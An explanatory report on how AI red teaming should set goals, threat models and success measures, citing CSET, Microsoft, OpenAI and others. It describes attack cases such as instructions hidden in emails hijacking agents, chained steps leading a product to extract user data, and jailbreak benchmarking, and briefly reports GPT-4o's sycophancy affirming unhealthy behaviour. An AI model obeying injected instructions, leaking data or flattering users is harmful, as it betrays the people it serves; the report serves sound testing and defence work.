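# What AI Red Teaming Needs to Produce Reliable Information: Goals, Roles and Coordination

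## What AI red teaming is and what makes its results reliable

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to learn how it fails. A tester, either a person or another AI system, tries to get the target to behave in harmful or unintended ways. A judge, also human or automated, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Companies red team their products before release, and some governments run their own tests to check the companies' safeguards.

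Many large developers have published frameworks for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks commonly require developers to analyze the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and red teaming often informs that analysis. A decision to release a model may therefore depend partly on what a red team found or failed to find.

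### A small exercise, step by step

In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one challenge was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number. Because the number was fake, a successful attack would harm no one.

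Suppose the organisers give a chatbot an invented card number and tell it never to disclose it. The tester types a prompt, the text the model responds to, asking outright for the number. The chatbot declines, so the tester rephrases the request and tries again, keeping a log, for up to half an hour. If a number appears, the judge compares it with the one on file. If they match, the tester writes up a finding that includes the whole conversation, the model version and the settings, and the developer then tries to fix the weakness. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British regulator Ofcom, describes a similar sequence in four stages: assemble a team and set objectives, attack, analyse the outputs, and act on them.

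The chatbot's refusal is a safeguard. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also add filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts or responses. Because filters are separate from the model, the difference between a model and a system matters here. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters.

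The target system is the model plus whatever safeguards, tools and settings are part of the test. For example, if a filter blocks every sixteen-digit number, the model may reveal the secret in half of all conversations without the user ever seeing it. A chatbot connected to a customer database may leak card numbers from there even if the model never reveals its own secret.

Members of Microsoft's in-house red team, which had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, strongly favor testing whole systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) warn that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's filters and databases will probably miss weaknesses there. In one operation, the team chained several steps together until the product ran code that extracted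 private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the model would have had no code to run and no user data to expose. Testing the bare model is still useful because it shows how much the filters block.

### From war games to prompts

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted, by their account, in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. In cybersecurity, a red team came to mean people with offensive skills who try to get into a particular network or building as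 a real intruder would, and roles for defenders and referees developed around them.

With the move to generative AI, most red teaming work became prompting. CSET noted after DEF CON that some experts regard this as closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the older sense. The focus on prompting also shifts attention towards safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) and away from security (defence against malicious actors), although an attacker can steal a model's files without prompting it. Red teams also no longer always simulate an attacker, and Microsoft's team sometimes plays an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

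Success is also harder to judge in AI red teaming than in network security, where an intruder either has access to the network or does not. People can look at the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues regret that AI companies mostly red team things they have already built. They say red teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out. They want "macro-level" red teaming of a system's whole life, from first idea to retirement, alongside "micro-level" red teaming of the model. Their historical complaint seems fair, but their proposal stretches the term a long way, since a team that asks whether a product should exist at all needs different people and evidence from a team that tests it with prompts.

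### Three activities under one name

Official sources have not settled on a definition of AI red teaming. The October 2023 US executive order on AI described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which, read literally, would exclude Microsoft's own team. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, whose scope includes definitions and terminology. Meanwhile, people use the term for at least three kinds of work.

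Some exercises search for unknown failures, so the testers work without a fixed list of harms and follow up whatever looks odd. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft contrast this with benchmarking, in which evaluators put the same set of questions to every model. A benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the Microsoft team connected one to speech software and built a mock automated phone scam to find out what the harm might look like.

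Other exercises test whether safeguards prevent a harm that the sponsor has named in advance. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, places these tests after the developer has installed the safeguards. It advises repeating them when the model changes, gains a tool or becomes part of a larger system.

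Capability elicitation, by contrast, aims to find out the most a model can do. Evaluators therefore generally test the model before developers add guardrails, and they may train it further or give it extra tools.

The meaning of a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. In a safeguard test, it is the result the developer hopes for. In capability elicitation, it is closer to missing data, because a model that declines to answer has not shown whether it could have answered. In an open search, it shows only that someone has checked for one possible problem. If testers mix these activities, they can't interpret the results, because a low rate of harmful answers might mean that the safeguards are strong or that the model is too weak to do the harmful task. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a small model resists an attack only because it cannot understand it. For safeguard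 tests, CSET has suggested comparing the model with an unguarded version of itself. If the unguarded version cannot do the task either, the guarded version's refusals provide little evidence about its safeguards.

### Four tests of a reliable result

Red teaming often serves as what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call an "existence proof": it produces an example of bad behaviour, and the example is the point. Increasingly, they observe, people also use it to produce numbers, above all the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. Both kinds of result can be reliable information. Either one has to pass four tests: another team could reproduce it, it measures what it claims to measure, it comes with a statement of its limits, and someone can act on it. (Statisticians use "reliability" more narrowly, for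 how much a measurement varies from sample to sample.)

To reproduce a finding, a second team needs a record of how the first team got it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists what evaluators should document: the version of the system, the environment, the task, the procedure for eliciting behaviour, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. The finding should also include the number of attempts, because many systems give different responses to the same prompt. If the card number comes out once in fifty attempts, the leak is real, but a second team that tries five times will probably not find it.

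A reproducible result can still be wrong. If the chatbot, under pressure, makes up a sixteen-digit number and a careless judge records a leak, any team could reproduce that result without measuring disclosure of the secret. Chouldechova and colleagues define measurement validity as the extent to which an instrument measures what it purports to measure. In red teaming, the instrument includes the prompts and the judge as well as the model.

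The limits of the testing are the easiest of the four to report. If the testers worked only in English, for half an hour each, through the chat window of one version of the model, the reader needs to know, because the model may behave differently in another language or in the next version.

Red teaming results also need to be useful to the people who fix the system. A logged conversation helps an engineer much more than a report that a chatbot failed 12 per cent of the time. Someone also has to be responsible for fixing the problems. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it hard to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to deploy. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without that follow-through "performative".

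### What an exercise cannot prove

A single leaked card number proves that the chatbot can leak, but failed attempts can't rule out a leak, because nobody can try every possible prompt and conversation in every setting where people might use the system. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the system could do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some users.

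A red team that finds nothing still provides some evidence, and how much depends on who searched, how hard they tried and what access they had. CSET sensibly suggests treating a red-teaming result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The result may change if the model, its guardrails or the people on the red team change.

That description came out of a workshop in December 2024, at which CSET brought together people from academia, government and the private sector. It grouped the difficulties they raised under four heads:

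- **Measurement.** Nobody has an agreed measure of "safe", and people tend to hear "we will red team this model" as a promise that the model will be safe. One proposal was to compare the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one text into another. That would be a rough gauge at best, since a single word can matter more than a rewritten paragraph.
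- **Scoping.** Most exercises take one model in isolation. How much a language model helps a cyberattacker depends also on the attacker's skill and on the network under attack, and a test of the model alone leaves the network out.
- **Transparency.** Companies keep their methods private for commercial and security reasons, some of them good ones, and this slows the growth of shared best practice.
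- **Incentives.** Legal liability might push developers to test more thoroughly, but it is hard to put a figure on the harm that an AI output does.

These views come from one gathering, and the participants disagreed even about whether red teaming has to be adversarial. A survey from the same year provides stronger evidence that the problems were real.

### What practice looked like in 2024

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon studied what people were doing when they said they were red teaming. They examined six publicly reported exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also classified 104 research papers and read public comments from organisations and individuals to NIST, the US standards agency.

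Goals ranged from specific national-security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Broad threat models, which state only loosely who might cause harm and how, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped this breadth would produce variety, but some testers, short of time, kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with what the researchers call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts. Only 19 dealt solely with consentive risks, such as leaking private information, where people agree. The card number example is a consentive case, which is why it is so easy to judge.

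Team composition varied just as much, and resources varied with it. Some developers handpicked experts, some used crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some had language models attack other language models. Crowd testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the case studies mention red teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Two exercises that differ this much would probably find different things, even on the same model.

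The developers followed no standard for what they disclosed. In three of the six cases, the public could see examples of the harmful behaviour, and in one of those the developer released the full set of 38,961 attacks. No developer disclosed the complete cost. Red teamers found problems in all six cases, including some that more systematic methods seem to have missed, which is the survey's best argument for red teaming. No developer withheld its model as a result. The flaws may have been fixable, or the red teams may have had no power to stop a release, but the developers often published too little about their fixes for an outsider to tell.

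Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater", though they worked from public documents and acknowledged that companies may do better in private. They also wrote a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. The questions to settle beforehand are which version of which model will be tested, with what safeguards and against what threat, who will be on the team, and what will count as success. Those about the exercise itself cover the testers' time, computing power, access and instructions. Those for afterwards cover who sees the report, what the work cost, whether it met the criteria set at the start, and who is responsible for the repairs. The researchers presented the bank as a starting point and left its evaluation to later work. A follow-up by Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), *On the Framing Effect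 of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found wide variation in the instructions alone, which are only one of the items in the bank.

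## Setting the goal and the threat model

In an example from a CSET post on designing red-teaming exercises, a company's AI assistant can read, write and send email and search the company's private files. An order to "red team the assistant" would be too vague, because the company could have several different questions, and each needs a different exercise. It might want to know whether the assistant fails in ways nobody has thought of, whether its defences would stop a thief, whether the new version is safer than the old one, or whether to switch it on for all staff next week.

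### Four goals

| Goal | Design | Output | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover unknown failures | Varied testers with freedom to explore | Descriptions of failures, some of a new kind | These failures can happen |
| Test whether a safeguard holds | A fixed list of forbidden outcomes, tried with and without the safeguard | The effort testers needed, and how often they succeeded | The safeguard stops, or slows, attackers like these |
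| Compare two systems or versions | The same attack goals, limits and judge for both | A difference between two rates | One resists these attacks better under these conditions |
| Inform a release decision | Tests of the system as users will meet it, plus a threshold set in advance | An estimate of risk, with a margin for error | Release, restrict or wait |

An open search can find failures that nobody would have listed in advance. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This showed that the failure was possible, but a handful of conversations can't show how common it is. OpenAI then built repeatable evaluations that detect when the model strays from its preset voices.

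A safeguard test starts with a statement of what must not happen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to turn their policies into requirements. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. It then lists its safeguards and gathers evidence that they work, with red teaming as one of several sources. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough.

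*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through such a test for an imaginary developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the system to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. The resulting curve is more useful than a pass or a fail because a determined attacker can probably beat most safeguards eventually. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft likewise say that the aim of security in general is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

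Red teaming results for two systems are comparable only if the attacks were made under the same conditions and with the same goals. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would accept a trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, however many patients took part. A company makes a similar mistake if security experts attack its old assistant for a week and office staff attack the new one for an afternoon. To make the attack goals match, Chouldechova and colleagues want the threat model to specify a probability distribution over them.

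A red team alone can't supply all the information a release decision needs. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm compared with conventional tools. A harmful answer may matter less than it seems if a fraudster could get the same help from a search engine. In the worked safety case, the developer feeds the testers' curves into a model of how much the safeguards would deter real attackers, then compares the expected harm with a threshold. That calculation also relies on capability tests and on judgements about who the attackers are, so even careful red teaming won't make the final estimate precise.

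One event can serve two goals if the organisers keep them separate. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, where testers attacked office software that four AI model owners had submitted. The organisers wanted to find weaknesses in the products and to learn whether NIST AI 600-1, a US government document on the risks of generative AI, was a useful framework for this testing. Even if a product had resisted every attack, the testers could still have reported that the framework's categories were hard to apply.

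### Why a safeguard test needs an unguarded version

Suppose testers attempt a hundred harmful tasks with the email assistant and succeed at five. They then repeat the tasks with the safeguards switched off. If they now succeed at ninety, the safeguards are stopping nearly all the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If they succeed at only six, the safeguards are stopping almost nothing, and most attempts fail because the assistant is bad at the tasks, which may change with the next update.

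Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what each combination of results would mean for a developer:

| | Guarded version refuses | Guarded version complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguarded version lacks dangerous capabilities** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Perhaps safe to release, but fix the safeguards before building a more capable model |
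| **Unguarded version has dangerous capabilities** | Perhaps safe to offer through the developer's own servers; protect the model's files from theft | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

They tested this on four models from 2024. They had no access to unguarded versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. To measure refusals, they used 39 open-ended questions that sounded more like dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15 per cent. Although o1 refused about as often as Claude and Gemini, it scored 70 to 75 per cent on the chemistry questions, compared with 55 per cent for Claude and 45 per cent for Gemini. Its safeguards were therefore blocking access to more knowledge, and a failure would matter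 more.

The numbers are weak evidence about any of these models, because 10 to 15 per cent of 39 questions is about four to six answers, and the questions were plain requests, with no attempt to get round a refusal. They work well as an illustration, which is how Bowen and colleagues present them.

An unguarded version of a model can be difficult to get. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, in which case no earlier unguarded version exists and they have to build a "helpful-only" one specially. A raw early snapshot is a poor substitute because, as Ahmad and colleagues note, such models tend to be harder to use and less helpful, so a test on one could understate what the finished model can do. Someone should also check that the unguarded version really is unguarded. Bowen and colleagues point out that models Meta had described as tested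 "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

A developer about to release a model seems to need only one of the two tests if the unguarded model can't do anything dangerous, because its refusals then hardly matter. The argument for a single test is much less convincing when a dangerous model reliably refuses, because an attacker who gets past the refusals, or steals the model's files, gets all of its hidden abilities. Bowen and colleagues answer the argument for a single test by saying that developers also need to plan for the next model and for the worst case.

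### The parts of a threat model

Once the organisers have a goal, they need to say what they are worried about. CSET describes a threat model as an account of the AI system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including how people use the system. Ahmad and colleagues express the same idea as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful result.

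For the email assistant, CSET starts with privileges, meaning what the system can do. The assistant can read, write and send email and access private company data. The human actors are attackers who know something about the assistant and want to trick it into sharing that data. The vulnerability is that the assistant may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message. The downstream harm is that the company's finances, customer details or plans become public, or someone uses them against the company. As possible defences, CSET suggests that the assistant ignore malicious instructions in emails and flag the attacker to human support staff.

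An organiser can work out much of the test from this description. The testers play outsiders, so they may send the assistant messages but may not log in as employees. The organiser plants a fake confidential file, and the testers succeed if its contents reach an outside address. Somebody also has to check whether the support staff receive an alert, because the assistant's replies show only half of the defence.

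Changing any one part changes the test:

- **Privileges.** If the assistant can draft emails but not send them, it can't leak the file alone. The testers now have to find out whether a busy employee would approve a draft that contains it.
- **Human actors.** If the worry is a well-meaning employee who asks the assistant to tidy up a mailbox, hidden instructions are beside the point. The testers should write ordinary, slightly vague requests and see what goes wrong.
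- **Vulnerability.** If the weakness is that the assistant mixes up recipients with similar names, the organiser needs a realistic address book more than a skilled attacker.
- **Downstream harm.** If the company fears deletion more than disclosure, a planted secret is no use, and the judge has to compare the files before and after.
- **Defence.** If the company adds a filter on outgoing mail, the organiser should run the test with the filter on and off.

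CSET's other example, a general chatbot that knows some law, has a threat model that differs in nearly every part. The chatbot can only talk to users. The danger is that users, who mean no harm and may have no legal training, act on false advice and get fined. Both products could use the same language model, but the chatbot's red team would need a lawyer and the assistant's would need someone who understands email security.

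*AI safety is not a model property*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, takes this reasoning further and argues that a safety question is meaningless unless it specifies a context. A model that writes a friendly payment reminder cannot determine whether the email will go to a customer or to a fraud victim. This is a good reason to write a threat model before testing.

### Microsoft's scheme

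Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of their team's operations under five headings: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. The headings overlap with CSET's, but the tactics and techniques heading also covers the procedure, meaning the steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack.

The Microsoft team recommends starting with the impact, even though it comes last in the scheme. Testers first decide what harm they are worried about, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. It helps them to consider what the system can do and where people will use it. A language model poses much less risk when it helps with short stories than when it summarises patients' medical records. Teams that start from a favourite attack may produce a clever result that has little to do with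 real harm.

Several of the team's eight lessons bear on the choice of goal and threat model, including one about the attacker's sophistication. Much academic work assumes an attacker who can inspect a model's internals and calculate the ideal input, but most commercial systems don't give outsiders that access, and real attackers tend to use simpler methods. A company whose threat model assumes the sophisticated attacker could spend its time on the less likely danger.

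In one operation, testers playing ordinary users asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because a single picture of a male boss doesn't show that the generator is biased. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user comes across it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, but most safety research assumes an adversary.

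Ordinary software flaws still matter. The team found that a video-processing application used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit by uploading a specially made file, potentially gaining access to internal resources. The flaw was unrelated to the AI model, which is another reason to test whole systems.

These lessons come from experience, and Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with five case studies. They don't compare operations that began with impacts to operations that began elsewhere, so their advice is plausible but untested. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) also want testing tied to actual products, and say that clear product safety specifications should take priority over abstract social biases or ethical principles. A test for social bias, such as Microsoft's test of the image generator, can fit this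 approach if the company writes a specification like "does not assume that bosses are men", which gives the test a clear standard.

### Tools carry threat models too

CSET compares choosing software tools for red teaming to equipping a team for a break-in test at a bank. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a smooth talker persuading an employee to open the vault gives the team personnel files. Testing the vault with lockpicks doesn't show whether an employee could be persuaded to open it, but a manager who reads "vault not breached" may feel safe from both threats.

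Red-teaming software raises the same problem because its developers had particular attacks in mind when they wrote it. CSET examined 23 tools. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts. The tools that run tests ranged between two types:

- **Benchmark-style tools** run a ready-made set of prompts. They are convenient and can get through a large number of tests at once, but their threat model is fixed. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, centres on attacks that use unusual prompts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions.
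- **Evaluation harnesses** supply the machinery and leave the content to the team. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, works with many kinds of AI system, but testers must bring their own data and write their own code. A team without programmers may be stuck with whatever threat model the developers built in.

Now suppose the company worries that its email assistant might destroy some of the company's digital infrastructure while trying to help an employee. It picks a popular tool that tries to trick assistants into emailing out confidential data. The tool runs ten thousand attacks and every one fails. The result is accurate, but it concerns a different actor, a different harm and a different kind of mistake. A manager could easily read it as evidence that the assistant is safe.

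The way tools score and report results can also mislead. Over half of the tools CSET assessed used an AI model to judge responses, and none explicitly supported human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the scores were. Many tools reduce a run to a few summary numbers, so a team can't check whether the responses were scored correctly unless it keeps the full log of prompts and responses.

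CSET found the tools through people in the red-teaming community and reviewed their features but didn't measure how many failures each tool missed. The survey therefore shows how a mismatch could produce false reassurance, but not how often it does. CSET advises teams to compare a tool's threat model with their own before using it, and to ask whether the tool reaches the system the way a real attacker would.

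### Do narrow goals hide surprises?

A precise goal and threat model can exclude important failures. Majumdar and colleagues argue that current red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks failures that emerge when models, people and organisations interact. Several AI agents might each pass their own tests but fail when they interact. Some effects, such as changes in how people behave or work, appear slowly. A test of whether outsiders can steal data through the email assistant would not reveal that employees had stopped reading contracts because the assistant summarises them. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world.

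*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) raises a related worry about who defines problematic behaviour and whose interests the exercise protects. The company that buys the email assistant will naturally think of its own secrets first. People who email the company, whose messages the assistant also reads, might draw up a different threat model.

The usual reply is to run open and focused rounds separately. OpenAI did something like this with its image generator DALL-E 3. Open-ended testing exposed gaps in several areas, including images that could spread misinformation, and OpenAI then used the testers' prompts as the starting point for automated evaluations in some of those areas. Separate rounds make sense because broad and narrow instructions steer testers towards different things, and a success rate means little when testers were free to attempt different things. Majumdar and colleagues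 also see a role for focused testing. They call their broad and narrow levels complementary and want findings from each to inform the other.

The reply works only if the open round takes place. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour. Commitments elsewhere can lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats open-ended red teaming for unknown risks as a separate criterion and gives one developer's framework 7 per cent on it. That framework mentioned red teaming and subject experts but included very little about method. The score reflects only what the developer wrote, and its practice may be better.

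Even a well-run open round would miss some of the problems that concern Majumdar and colleagues. For example, a few days of prompting can't show whether employees will come to rely on the assistant too much. CSET suggests also releasing the system to small groups of users, which would at least show how people behave with it. Detecting slow changes requires continued monitoring after launch.

### Writing the decision down first

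Bowen and colleagues' small study also shows how much a release decision depends on the threshold a company sets. If a score of 60 per cent on the chemistry questions is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and o1 might be safe to offer only with restrictions. If anything up to 80 per cent is acceptable, all four models might be fit for release, though GPT-4o's safeguards would still need work before a more capable successor is released. A company that sets its threshold after seeing the scores can therefore choose the result it wants, and by then it may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

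For the email assistant, the company could write rules like these before testing starts. If the planted file leaves the company even once, the assistant loses its permission to send email until a fix has passed a retest. If the testers get the file into a draft but no further, the assistant launches with a human approving each message. If they do neither in forty hours, it launches in one department for a month. Writing these rules down is also an easy way to find out whether the exercise is pointless, because the red team can't inform the decision if every possible result leads to a full launch next week.

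Governments have pushed large developers in this direction. The UK government's *Emerging processes frontier AI safety* described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific measures at each one, and being ready to pause if those measures were not in place. Under the European Commission's more detailed code, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and add a safety margin in case, for example, the tests missed some of what the model can do. They go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model, add protections and assess it again.

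Developers can also keep using a threshold after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends that they continue collecting evidence, for instance by paying outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, it recommends that they improve the safeguards or change the deployment.

An open search is harder to plan for, because nobody can set a threshold for a failure they haven't imagined. The company can still decide in advance who will assess unexpected findings and who has the power to delay a launch. Ahmad and colleagues write that teams at OpenAI first ask whether an existing policy covers the behaviour that testers found. If none does, the teams have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues, themselves OpenAI researchers, also say that red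 teaming needs thresholds that come from outside the company. A company that sets its own threshold, even well in advance, can choose one it expects to pass.

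## Defining and measuring a successful attack

Suppose the company with the email assistant decides before testing that it will launch only if fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and the testers report that 4 per cent did. That figure depends on what the judge counted as a success, which attacks the testers tried and how often they tried each one, and other choices could have produced a figure of 40 per cent for the same assistant.

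Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft describe how to turn a vague concept such as safety into a rate that people can interpret. They borrow from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

### From "safety" to a success rate

For the email assistant, "safe" could mean that it keeps secrets, that it never deletes important files or that it is polite to customers. Chouldechova and colleagues want organisers to pick a meaning and define it precisely before they write any tests. They call the definition a probabilistic threat model, because it adds enough detail to an ordinary threat model to define a probability. It has three parts:

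- **Success criteria** determine whether a given response to a given request counts as undesirable behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an "oracle" that applies the criteria without ever making a mistake, as an ideal expert on company policy might.
- **The distribution of goals** covers what attackers might want and how likely each goal is. Perhaps 70 per cent of goals concern customer details and 30 per cent concern the company's finances.
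- **Conditions** cover the attackers' knowledge, resources and constraints, such as whether they can practise on the real assistant or only on a similar one.

Together these define the true success probability, written α (alpha). It is the chance that an attack under these conditions meets the criteria, for a goal picked at random from the distribution. Nobody can observe α, because nobody has an infallible oracle or the time to test every goal. Organisers have to make do with a list of test goals and a fallible judge, which give them an estimate:

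attack success rate = goals the judge counts as met ÷ goals tested

The attack success rate estimates α from a sample, much as an opinion poll estimates an election result. Despite its name, it is a count of goals met, not of attacks that worked. If testers send twenty emails to get one file and only the last one works, many studies record one goal met out of one.

The same model can have very different attack success rates under different test conditions. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether instructions hidden in emails or files could hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time against agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A red team that was able to study the model then developed new attacks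 for it, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues name two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the true probabilities behind the rates must give us information about which system is safer or which attack is better. A medical trial that compared two-year survival with three-year survival would fail this requirement. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a good measure of the true probability behind it. A larger sample doesn't help meet either requirement, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what may be the wrong quantity.

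Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison can be unfair even when it uses the same test on both systems. If a developer has trained the new version of its system on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing for both versions. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different tests. A study of toxic speech in Canada, for example, would need one definition of toxicity but separate procedures for English and French.

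### What counts as success

A precise definition of undesirable behaviour can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if researchers defined it as any response containing the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

Studies use several similar-sounding definitions of a successful attack. Success may mean that the model did not refuse, that its response broke a policy, that it gave useful help or that the harmful task was completed. The choice of definition greatly affects the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and scoring the responses in three ways. One method succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when success meant that the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases.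 When success instead required an answer that an AI judge rated specific and convincing, the same method succeeded in 2.7 per cent of cases and fell from first place among the eight to last.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 responses that this method drew from one model. In 31 of them, the model returned the request without refusing or answering it.

Cybersecurity makes the definition harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds the open entry points on a network, which a security team would close and a criminal would use to get in. The paper describes how Scale AI, its authors' company, deals with this overlap. Scale AI sells red teaming to AI labs, businesses and public bodies, so it has an interest in presenting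 its method well.

Scale AI's graders give each conversation two scores. They first score what the user asked for, from the prompt alone. They then read the response and score how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Someone given working code only has to find a target, while someone given an explanation also has to write the code. Oathout and colleagues separate the two steps because the same prompt looks malicious after a dangerous answer and innocent after a harmless one.

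The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, since an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, so developers can't get a perfect result by making the model refuse everything.

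Oathout and colleagues also advise agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. For example, when the company with the email assistant sets its launch threshold, it should decide whether summarizing the secret file, or merely confirming that it exists, counts as a leak.

Even "uplift", Scale AI's word for how much a response helps, has more than one meaning. Scale AI asks what the user still has to supply, so working code would score high even if anyone could have found it online. Vaccaro and colleagues count only the help beyond conventional tools and might put that code's uplift close to zero. Both definitions are reasonable, but two teams using them on the same transcripts could report very different rates.

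### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

The list of test goals can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had published in 2024 for a large comparison of attack methods. The requests covered 16 categories of forbidden use, drawn from the policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI.

When Chu and colleagues made these requests without using any attack, the most resistant model complied with 31 per cent of them and the least resistant with 52 per cent. In some categories, the rate reached 80 to 94 per cent. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that the "adult content" category included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

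Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one request would clearly break the policy, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that complied with eight of the ten requests would therefore have committed at most one clear violation.

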